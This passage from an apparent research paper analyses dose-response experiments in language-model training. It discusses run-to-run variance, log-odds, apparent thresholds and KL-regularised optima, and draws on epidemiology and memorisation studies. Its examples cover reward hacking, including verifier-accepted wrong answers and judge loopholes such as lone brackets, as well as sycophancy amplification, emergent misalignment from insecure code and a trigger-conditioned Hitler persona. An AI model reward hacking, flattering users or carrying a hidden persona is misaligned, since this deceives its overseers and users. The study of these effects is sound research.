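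A model may also fail to show a behaviour because it lacks the skill. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) found no reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task) in some short reinforcement learning runs, but warns that the agents may have been too poor at the task to hack it. Experiments that vary the number of training steps should therefore also measure how well the model does the task.

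### Variation between runs

Drawing more answers from a model shows more precisely how that model behaves. But a claim about a dose concerns all the models that training at that dose might have produced, and these differ by chance. Suppose an arm has $S$ runs with $n$ sampled answers each, and the runs' underlying rates scatter around their mean $p$ with standard deviation $s$. The variance of the arm's average is then approximately

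$$\frac{s^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Sn}$$

where the left-hand term comes from differences between runs and the right-hand term from sampling answers. With $p = 0.2$, $n = 1000$, $S = 3$ and $s = 0.08$, the terms are 0.00213 and 0.00005, and the standard error (the square root of their sum) is about 0.047. An experimenter who treats all 3,000 answers as independent leaves out the first term and gets 0.007.

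The mistake is large enough to change a conclusion. If one arm averages 20% and the next 30%, the difference is about nine standard errors by the wrong calculation and 1.5 by the right one. Unlimited sampling from the same three models would only lower the standard error to 0.046. Splitting the original number of answers across six runs, with 500 answers each, would lower it to 0.033. For the same reason, a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has to resample whole runs as well as answers.

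Variation between runs can matter this much in practice. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed. The benchmark's 1,000 questions implied a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, and variation between runs was about twice that. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs with a reward for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Each run's effect was statistically significant against its own controls, but the sign changed with the seed. Three runs with a reward for faithful reasoning scored between +0.063 and +0.110, so a comparison using one run per reward could have found a higher score for either reward.

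Three runs also give a poor estimate of $s$ itself. The usual remedy is to pool the information from all arms, weighting each arm's variance by its number of runs minus one. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) combined five runs of one training configuration with pairs of runs from 15 others. That yields 19 independent pieces of information about chance variation, although no single configuration supplied more than four. Pooling assumes that chance variation is equally large everywhere, which is doubtful for a behaviour rate. An arm in which no run ever shows the behaviour has no variation between runs, while an arm in the middle of the curve may have a great deal. (The scatter of observed rates also includes sampling noise, so $p(1-p)/n$ has to come off before it estimates $s^2$.)

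The formula also applies to the conditional misalignment results. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o's rate rose by 2.7 points between the 20% and 90% mixtures. With three runs per arm, that difference exceeds two standard errors only if $s$ is below about 1.7 points, even if sampling noise is ignored. GPT-4.1's rate rose by 12.1 points, which would exceed two standard errors with an $s$ of up to 7.4 points. The evidence that more insecure code produces more misalignment over this range is therefore much stronger for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4o, most of the increase occurred by 20%. Comparing only two arms ignores the data from the others, which trend tests use.

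### Graded and all-or-none responses

An average behaviour rate of 20% may mean that every run misbehaves in a fifth of its answers, or that a quarter of the runs misbehave in 80% of their answers and the rest never do. The average curve can be identical whether a higher dose slightly strengthens the tendency in every run (a graded response) or makes each run more likely to acquire the tendency at all (an all-or-none response).

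In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the last layers of a small Qwen2.5 model and continued its training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They did 80 runs at each mixture fraction. When 5% of the data was MMLU, most models scored near zero because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every model scored around 25% or higher.

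They also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, the correct grammatical one and a shortcut based on word order, and other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of those other sentences favoured the grammatical rule, average accuracy on test sentences that distinguish the rules rose from near zero to 80%, but individual runs scored either zero or 80 to 100%. Raising the percentage made models more likely to learn the correct rule, though some runs learned the shortcut even at 100%. The distribution of scores also depended on model size. When 90% of the other sentences favoured the grammatical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero.

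All-or-none responses can easily make the results of small experiments misleading. If a quarter of runs switch, the chance that none of three runs does so is $0.75^3$, or 42%. The arm would then show a rate of zero, while another arm at the same dose with one switched run would show 27%. A sweep with one run per dose is even less reliable, because it shows a jump wherever the first switched run falls. Plotting every run as its own point, instead of only the mean, gives readers a chance to notice the all-or-none pattern.

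Large chat models can vary just as widely. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers consistent with Hitler's biography. They put an instruction about adopting an unexpected character before every training example, hoping to confine the persona to that context. When they tested the models with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never identified themselves as Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. They excluded one of the ten runs because it showed the persona even without an instruction. That exclusion suits an analysis of models in which the method seemed to work, but an arm's behaviour rate has to include every run, because excluding runs based on their behaviour biases the average.

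### Probability and log-odds

A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are equal on the probability scale, but on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the first is a shift of 0.70 and the second is a shift of 0.04. Probability is useful for reporting how often users will meet the behaviour, while log-odds are usually better for comparing the effect of a dose on prompts with different starting rates.

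A real change in a model hardly shows when the behaviour's rate is near 0%. An increase of one unit of log-odds raises a rate of 22% to 43%, but a rate of 0.4% only to 1.1%. A dose could therefore have the same effect in log-odds under a coding prompt and an ordinary prompt, but appear to matter only under the coding prompt, where the behaviour is more common. Curves flatten near 100% for the same reason.

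Log-odds magnify differences between rates near 0% or 100%, including differences caused by noise. In another of their experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. In log-odds, this difference is 2.3 units, as large as a rise from 9% to 50%. But three runs with 800 answers each provide at most 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten answers. A rate of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, so analysts often add half a count to both categories before taking the logarithm. A zero should also be reported with an upper limit, because even if none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the model's true rate could still be about 0.4%.

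### Pass/fail measures and sudden jumps

Researchers have argued for years about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly, and the argument applies to doses as well as model size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many apparent jumps come from the choice of measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple form of the mechanism, in which a model has a continuous score $Z$ but the benchmark reports only how often $Z$ passes a cut-off $\tau$. The reported rate can then change sharply while $Z$ changes gradually.

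Judging answers against a cut-off can distort the shape of a dose-response curve. Suppose each increase in dose lowers a model's average alignment score by 10 points, from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20, and the scores of individual answers are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 10. If answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, the rates of misalignment are 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. The plot appears to have a threshold in the middle, although each increase in dose lowered the average score by the same amount.

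Some jumps remain even under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked multiple-choice performance through pretraining using accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three improved abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks that show jumps under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and translation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss in their MMLU experiment, the runs trained on the 10% mixture still fell into separate groups, and in some other arms groups appeared that had not been visible with accuracy. Their result also suggests another possible source of jumps, since a single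 run can switch abruptly while the probability of switching rises smoothly with the dose.

For a harmful behaviour, the pass/fail rate may still matter most, because users receive whole answers and not average scores. An experimenter who keeps the raw scores can report both the rate and the average, and redraw the curve with other cut-offs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) moved its cut-off for misalignment from 50 to 90 in a comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. The rates changed, but the direction of the effect stayed the same for all four models and three tasks. A before-and-after comparison has only two points, so it can't show whether a threshold in a dose-response curve would remain if the cut-off changed. Telling real thresholds from apparent ones requires further tests and more closely spaced doses.

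## The curves that simple theory predicts

Two short calculations predict how the rate of a behaviour should change with the strength of the reward. One gives the behaviour rate once training has settled, when a KL penalty balances the reward, and the other gives how fast the behaviour spreads before then. Either can produce a curve that looks like a threshold, even though nothing special happens at any particular dose.

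### Where training settles

For a single prompt, the expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over replies, so the two terms of the training objective combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The products $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a probability distribution, $\pi^*$. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best possible distribution is therefore

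$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Training that reaches this optimum multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Now suppose that the reward is a bonus $w$ for replies that show the behaviour and zero for all others. If the starting rate is $p_0$, the optimum multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $e^{w/\beta}$, so that

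$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{w}{\beta}$$

The log-odds rise in a straight line as the bonus grows, and the rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the equivalent formula for a reward of 0 or 1. With a starting rate of 0.1% and $\beta=0.1$, it gives these values:

| Bonus $w$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
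| Log-odds | −6.9 | −4.4 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Behaviour rate | 0.1% | 1.2% | 13% | 52% | 96% |

The behaviour seems to switch on near $w=0.69$ in a plot of the rate, which passes 50% there, but the log-odds of the same data form a straight line with a slope of 10.

The KL penalty accounts for the shape. Training raises the rate until any further increase would add as much penalty as bonus. The penalty added per unit increase in rate is $\beta$ times the rise in log-odds so far. It has already reached 0.5 at a rate of 13% but is only 0.7 at 52%, so over this range a slightly larger bonus produces a much higher rate.

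The rate passes 50% when $w=\beta\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$. For a behaviour that starts at 10%, this happens at a bonus of 0.22, and the rate climbs visibly from the start. For one that starts at one in a million, it happens at 1.38, after a long flat stretch. In both cases, raising the rate from 10% to 90% takes about 0.44 more bonus. Apparent thresholds are therefore most likely for behaviours that the starting model hardly ever shows.

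The line stays straight if the reward has other components, provided they are the same in every arm. They multiply the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on $w$, so the slope is still $1/\beta$. However, the line then starts from the rate in the zero-dose control, which may be far from the rate in the untrained model.

If the experimenter varies the KL penalty instead of the bonus, the log-odds are linear in $1/\beta$, and halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling all the rewards. The $\beta$ needed to reach a given final rate also depends on the model's starting rate. Dymetman calculates that, with a bonus of 1, a final rate of 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the starting rate is 10%, but 0.45 if it is 50%.

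### How fast a behaviour spreads

The simplest model of training over time has only two possible replies, one of which shows the behaviour and earns $D$ more reward. A single parameter $z$ sets the log-odds of that reply. Without a KL penalty, the expected reward is a constant plus $Dp$, and a plain gradient step changes $z$ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=D\,p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\frac{dz}{dt}=D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

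Under this rule, training raises the rate of a rare behaviour slowly, for two reasons. The model seldom produces the behaviour, so training seldom reinforces it, and near 0% even a sizeable change in log-odds barely changes the rate. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general version of the first reason, which is that the gradient for an action is proportional to its probability times its advantage.

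A natural gradient corrects for the first problem by dividing the step by the sensitivity of the output distribution to the parameter, which is $p(1-p)$ in this model. The log-odds then rise at a constant speed $D$, and the rate grows logistically:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=D\,p(1-p)$$

This is also how an advantageous gene spreads through a population in simple evolutionary models, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) works out the correspondence for reinforcement learning. Solving the two equations gives the time each rule needs to bring the rate to 50%, in units of $1/D$:

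| Starting rate | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |

With the plain gradient and a starting rate of 0.1%, going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 905 of the 1,013 units needed to reach 50%, while going from 10% to 50% takes only 13. On a plot against training steps, the behaviour would seem absent for most of the run and then appear suddenly, even though the reward stayed the same throughout.

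Onset can therefore say more about the starting model than about the reward. Doubling $D$ halves the waiting time under both rules, but under the plain gradient a starting rate ten times as high cuts it by a factor of nine. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives an intermediate result in this model, about 63 units from a start of 0.1% with large groups, and makes the time independent of $D$.)

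Adding the KL penalty to the natural-gradient version connects the growth over time to the final rate. For a bonus $w$ and a starting log-odds of $z_0$, the solution is

$$z(t)=z_0+\frac{w}{\beta}\left(1-e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

At any point in training, the log-odds are linear in the bonus, with a slope that grows gradually toward $1/\beta$. In the example with $p_0=0.1\%$ and $\beta=0.1$, stopping every arm after 10 units of time would put the apparent threshold at a bonus of about 1.1. The threshold would be 0.8 after 20 units and 0.69 at convergence. Early in training, the slope is roughly equal to the training time $t$ regardless of $\beta$, so short runs with different KL penalties may produce nearly identical models.

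### Which behaviours optimisation amplifies

A learned reward model doesn't pay a fixed bonus for flattery, and flattering replies may score well or badly. Shapira and colleagues work out when optimising such a reward makes a behaviour more common. Let $b(y)$ be 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Written with $\beta$ multiplying the penalty, their result for the optimum is

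$$p^*-p_0=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(b,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

The behaviour becomes more common if, among the starting model's replies, those that show it tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$. In log-odds this becomes

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's replies with the behaviour, and $m_0$ the average over those without it. A fixed bonus is the special case in which $m_1=e^{w/\beta}$ and $m_0=1$.

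When the KL penalty is strong, only average rewards matter, and sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. As $\beta$ falls, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, and training can reduce sycophancy instead. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example of the following kind. Agreeing replies always earn 1, while corrections earn 0 except for an excellent one in a hundred, which earns 3. If the starting model agrees 50% of the time, the same reward gives an optimal rate of agreement of 70% at $\beta=1$, 60% at $\beta=0.5$ and 20% at $\beta=0.33$.

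A separate bonus for agreement can't cause such a reversal at the optimum, because it multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{w/\beta}$ and doesn't change $m_0$. This theory therefore predicts a monotone curve when experimenters vary a reward weight. If they vary the KL penalty instead, they need to know the whole distribution of rewards before they can expect a monotone curve.

Shapira and colleagues also relate the reward gap to the preferences of the people who compare replies. If the reward model fits those preferences exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one. A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Suppose that 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are slightly negative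 (−0.09), so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

One experiment tested the prediction about direction by sorting prompts according to whether agreeing or correcting replies had the higher average reward. It then used best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The replies used for sorting came from a different model, which makes the result more convincing than if the same replies had been used for both steps. But best-of-$N$ sampling doesn't update the model's parameters. The evidence from training is a single comparison, in which a model tuned with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than its predecessor.

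In this theory, the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the optimum from being more sycophantic than the starting model is $\lambda=\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty.

### When two behaviours earn the same reward

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects each answer. It may accept some wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call these accepted errors hacks in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* and examine when training makes them more common. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct answer.

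At the KL-penalised optimum, correct answers and hacks to the same prompt have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Gradient-based training can still change the ratio on the way. Let $p$ now be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, that is, the parameter changes that would make each group more common. Under a plain gradient with no KL penalty, Moya and colleagues derive

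$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The term containing $q$, called hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training pushes towards them more strongly as that share grows. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative enough to make hacks decline.

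With a separate parameter for each of the three groups, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2q$. The share of hacks then grows only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about mixtures of fixed behaviours. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start keeps growing relative to the other. A behaviour can therefore displace another during training even if both earn the same reward.

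In models that share parameters between groups, hacks can take over from a smaller starting share. Moya and colleagues trained simple models that choose one response per context, and varied the starting share of hacks. When it was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong. The model first learned from demonstrations of which 30% were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% were answers the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The verifier rewarded correct answers and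 hacks equally, so a preference for hacks in the reward can't explain this result. The hint may have made hacks easier to learn, since the model only had to copy it. The curves average five seeds that all used the same starting mixture, so this experiment doesn't show how the outcome depends on the initial share of hacks.

An experimenter can't tell from the training logs whether a verifier is accepting hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, answers and rewards would be exactly the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Measuring the rate of hacks therefore requires separate labels of correctness. When they labelled only a quarter of the accepted answers and used those labels to correct the training updates, the same language model ended up 95.2% correct.

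### Where real training departs from the theory

The logistic curve describes an exact optimum, which real training only approaches. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), PPO-style algorithms and GRPO optimise approximations to the KL-penalised objective. The network may also be unable to represent $\pi^*$. Dymetman argues that a very small $\beta$ then drives the model to repeat a few outputs, because a high rate matters far more than staying close to the starting model. The behaviour rate could then match the theory while the variety of replies collapses. He illustrates this with a toy model of three-token sequences, and presents it as a qualitative prediction, not as a theorem.

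Some training software doesn't even keep $\beta$ fixed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. That can erase the dose-response curve altogether. At the optimum for a single bonus, the KL divergence depends only on the starting and final rates:

$$\mathrm{KL}=p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

Raising a rate from 0.1% to 50% requires a KL divergence of 2.76. If the software adjusts $\beta$ to hold the divergence at that value, every positive bonus leads to a rate of 50%, because a larger $\beta$ offsets a larger bonus. GRPO's normalisation also flattens the curve if the bonus is the only reward that varies within a group.

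Another weakness of the growth law is that real models have many behaviours competing at once. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) simulated a choice between three actions from two starting points, with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% or 1%, 5% and 94%. From the better start, training came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. From the other, it first moved towards an inferior action and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. The behaviour with the highest reward can therefore lose ground for a long time to a more common rival, which the two-reply model rules out. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a related source of plateaus, in which a reinforcement learning system may learn one thing at a time because its current behaviour determines its future training data.

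The theory also treats each prompt separately, but a behaviour rate is an average over many prompts. Suppose half the prompts start at a rate of 0.1% and half at 10%, with $\beta=0.1$. Raising the bonus from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 2.5 to the log-odds on every prompt, but the average rate goes from 29% to 54%, a rise of only 1.0 in log-odds. So a bend in the log-odds plot of an average rate doesn't prove that the individual prompts depart from the logistic curve.

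Real models also apply what they learn on one prompt to others. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage the model chose each name about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same. If learning on each prompt were independent, accuracy on label B would not have changed. The theory therefore predicts little about behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, and behaviour rates are often measured on such prompts.

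## What a monotone relationship shows about cause

Suppose that researchers train models at several doses, and the behaviour rate rises from each arm to the next. To conclude that the signal caused the rise, they need four premises:

1. The experimenter set the dose.
2. Nothing else that affects the behaviour changed with the dose.
3. The measured rate means the same thing at every dose.
4. The rise is larger than chance variation between runs would produce.

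If all four premises hold, raising this signal raises the behaviour rate in this model, under this training recipe, over the range of doses tested. None of the premises requires more than two arms, so the reason to run more is what the intermediate doses add.

### The gradient in epidemiology

Much of the thinking about dose-response curves comes from epidemiology, where researchers usually cannot assign people to different doses, such as thirty years of smoking. A study of some 40,000 British doctors found lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. In *The environment and disease*, Hill (1965) included a biological gradient of this kind among nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. He thought the steady rise with the number of cigarettes added a great deal to the simpler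 fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often.

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes Hill's related argument that anyone who blames something other than smoking has to find a feature of life closely linked to both whether and how much people smoke. Hill argued that such a feature should be easy to detect. He did not intend his considerations as strict rules.

Kenneth Rothman and Noel Weiss objected that confounding can produce a gradient too. A rival cause is enough if it increases with the exposure and has a graded effect of its own. Down's syndrome, for example, becomes more common with each successive birth in a family. But mothers are also older at each birth, and the risk rises with the mother's age, so the gradient doesn't show that birth order itself affects the risk.

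In *Does a dose-response relationship reduce sensitivity to hidden bias?* (2003), the statistician Paul Rosenbaum addressed this disagreement with a calculation. Suppose that something unmeasured can make two people who look alike in the recorded data differ in their odds of exposure by a factor of up to $\Gamma$. In a randomised experiment, $\Gamma=1$. For each $\Gamma$, Rosenbaum computes the largest p-value the data could have under the hypothesis of no effect. The larger $\Gamma$ must be before this p-value exceeds 0.05, the harder it is to explain the association by hidden bias alone.

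A gradient can increase the bias that a result withstands, but some results withstand a large bias without a gradient. One of Rosenbaum's examples is DES, a drug that doctors once prescribed in pregnancy. A 1971 study matched each of eight young women who had a rare vaginal cancer with four controls. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 controls' mothers had. The study shows no gradient, yet a hidden bias would have to be about 7 to explain the result. If DES had no effect, a hidden bias of $\Gamma$ could raise the probability that the one exposed mother in a matched set was the patient's to at most $\Gamma/(\Gamma+4)$. For $\Gamma=7$, the probability that this happens in all seven sets with an exposed mother is at most $(7/11)^7$, or 0.042.

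By the same measure, *Design sensitivity in observational studies* (Rosenbaum, 2004) reports that the result of a study of heavy smoking and lung cancer withstands biases of up to about 6, while the result of a study of coffee and heart attacks could be explained by a bias of about 1.3. A large effect with no dose-response gradient can therefore be better evidence of cause than a small effect that has one.

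Hill wrote that the decisive question is whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the outcome occurs. Researchers who train models can often test this directly, but they have sometimes relied on doses already present in the data instead of setting the doses themselves.

### Doses found in the training data

Early research on memorisation shows the difference between a dose that researchers find and one that they assign. Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, and many passages appear more than once in web text. The number of copies of a passage is a naturally occurring dose, and the model's word-for-word repetition of it is the response.

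Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They took passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times in the Pile, gave the models everything except the last 50 tokens, and counted how often a model produced those 50 tokens exactly. The rate rose log-linearly, so each doubling in the number of copies added about the same amount to the rate.

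Nobody had chosen which passages occurred often in the training data. The highly duplicated ones include open-source licences and other standard wording, which a model might find easier to learn even from a single copy. Carlini and colleagues did check whether the text was predictable enough for any model to complete. GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection, completed only about 6% of the test passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size trained on the Pile. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The comparison shows that most of GPT-Neo's completions depended on having trained on the Pile, but it can't separate the effect of the number of copies from that of how easily a model learns each text.

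Stronger evidence came from models whose developers had changed the number of copies of passages in the training data. Carlini and colleagues compared a model trained on an ordinary web collection with one trained after repeated strings had been removed. For passages that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times, the memorisation rate fell from 3.6% to 1.2%. Removing duplicates did not help with passages that had occurred more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the procedure missed some near-copies, in which case the dose for those passages was lower than before but still well above zero.

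Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, assigned the presence of documents at random. From each of three text collections they took about two million documents and trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of them. For any document $x$, some models had trained on it and the others hadn't, so they could define

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\text{average accuracy on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training}\;-\;\text{average accuracy on } x \text{ without it}$$

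where accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Among news articles with at least one near-duplicate, this measure had a correlation of −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates. The more copies a text had, the *less* memorised it appeared to be.

The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different changes in dose. Leaving out one copy of a text doesn't remove the others. If an article has ten near-duplicates and each has a one-in-four chance of entering a training set, about 94% of the training sets without the article will still contain at least one near-duplicate. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the effect of adding one copy to whatever copies remained.

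On a log-linear curve, the effect of one more copy shrinks as the number of copies grows. If the rate is $a+b\ln n$ for a text with $n$ copies, one more copy adds $b\ln\frac{n+1}{n}$, which is $0.69b$ for the second copy but only $0.01b$ for the hundred-and-first. The effect of one more copy can therefore correlate negatively with duplication even when the curve rises throughout and repetition causes the whole rise.

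These two studies used models that are now small and old, and neither assigned different numbers of copies to comparable texts. The later Hubble models were trained on data in which passages had been inserted a randomly chosen number of times. The distinction between assigned and pre-existing doses still matters for behaviours such as sycophancy. Blank and colleagues, for example, took their doses from existing teacher models instead of assigning them.

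### When the other premises fail

Even when the experimenter sets the dose, changing it can change other things too. Raising a mixture fraction usually removes ordinary examples, and raising a reward weight under group normalisation weakens the other rewards. If a team trains its arms from the lowest dose to the highest and fixes software bugs along the way, the high-dose arms also have the newest code. Running the arms in random order prevents this last problem.

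Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran into a version of this difficulty in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and the only reward was the verdict of another language model acting as judge. Some of the judges they used accepted worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", and the trained model sometimes learned to produce these instead of solving the problem. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs, this happened with hard problems but not with easy ones, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.016).

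Difficulty is a plausible cause. When few answers in a group earn a reward, each success gets a large advantage, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted worthless answer got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. But the hard and easy sets also mixed problems from two sources in different proportions. Although the gap in advantage persisted within one source, they didn't train on sets drawn from a single source, so something else about the sources may have contributed to the difference in behaviour.

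The third premise failed in a test that Carlini and colleagues ran on T5, a family of models trained to fill in words deleted from a text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model restored every deleted token. Passages with 138 to 158 copies had a memorisation rate of at least 6.2%, while passages with 159 to 196 copies had a rate below 5.1%, each with 99.7% confidence. When they read the passages, they found that most in the first group consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to restore. A perfect score was therefore weaker evidence of memory in the first group than in the second, and collecting more data would only have measured this false drop more precisely.

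An experiment on a trained behaviour can go wrong in the same way if the test prompts or the judge's errors differ between arms.

Zhang and colleagues faced an extreme case of the fourth premise. If they had trained just two models that differed only in one document, chance variation between training runs would have overwhelmed that document's effect. To find out how many models they needed, they split their 400 models into separate sets and checked whether each set ranked the documents in the same order. Small sets disagreed, and agreement levelled off near its maximum at roughly 96 models per set. Most training signals are far stronger than one document among half a million, so a dose-response experiment can use fewer runs, though the number still depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between runs.

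### What intermediate doses add

When researchers assign the doses, they can establish an effect by comparing the control with a single dose. Intermediate doses help them estimate how much the behaviour changes per unit of dose, and can provide evidence against some rival explanations.

Suppose reward weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 give behaviour rates of 5%, 9% and 16%. The log-odds are −2.94, −2.31 and −1.66, which lie almost on a straight line. A developer could use that line to predict a rate of about 12% at a weight of 0.75, then train a model at that weight to test the prediction. With results only for weights of 0 and 1, the same prediction would rest on an untested assumption that the log-odds rise in a straight line. If a released model was trained with the signal at a weight of 0.1, an experimenter who has measured the effect at a weight of 1 can infer little about how much the signal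 contributed to that model's behaviour without knowing the shape of the curve in between.

Some rival explanations predict only a single step in the rate. Suppose that, because of a programming error, switching on a flattery bonus also loads a different prompt template that makes the model more flattering. The error affects every arm with a bonus equally, whatever the bonus's size, so the rate would jump between the control and the lowest dose and then stay level. A further rise among the arms with a bonus would be evidence that the template doesn't explain everything. Experimenters should test for this rise with the control left out, because including it can create an apparent trend. With rates of 5%, 20%, 20% and 20%, a straight line fitted through all four arms slopes upwards, although the size of the bonus makes no difference.

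A training signal can still cause a behaviour even if strengthening the signal doesn't make the behaviour more frequent. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with length rewards, a weight of 0.1 shortened answers as much as a weight of 1. Either group normalisation or a programming error can produce this pattern. To tell which is responsible, researchers need to inspect the advantages or change the normalisation.

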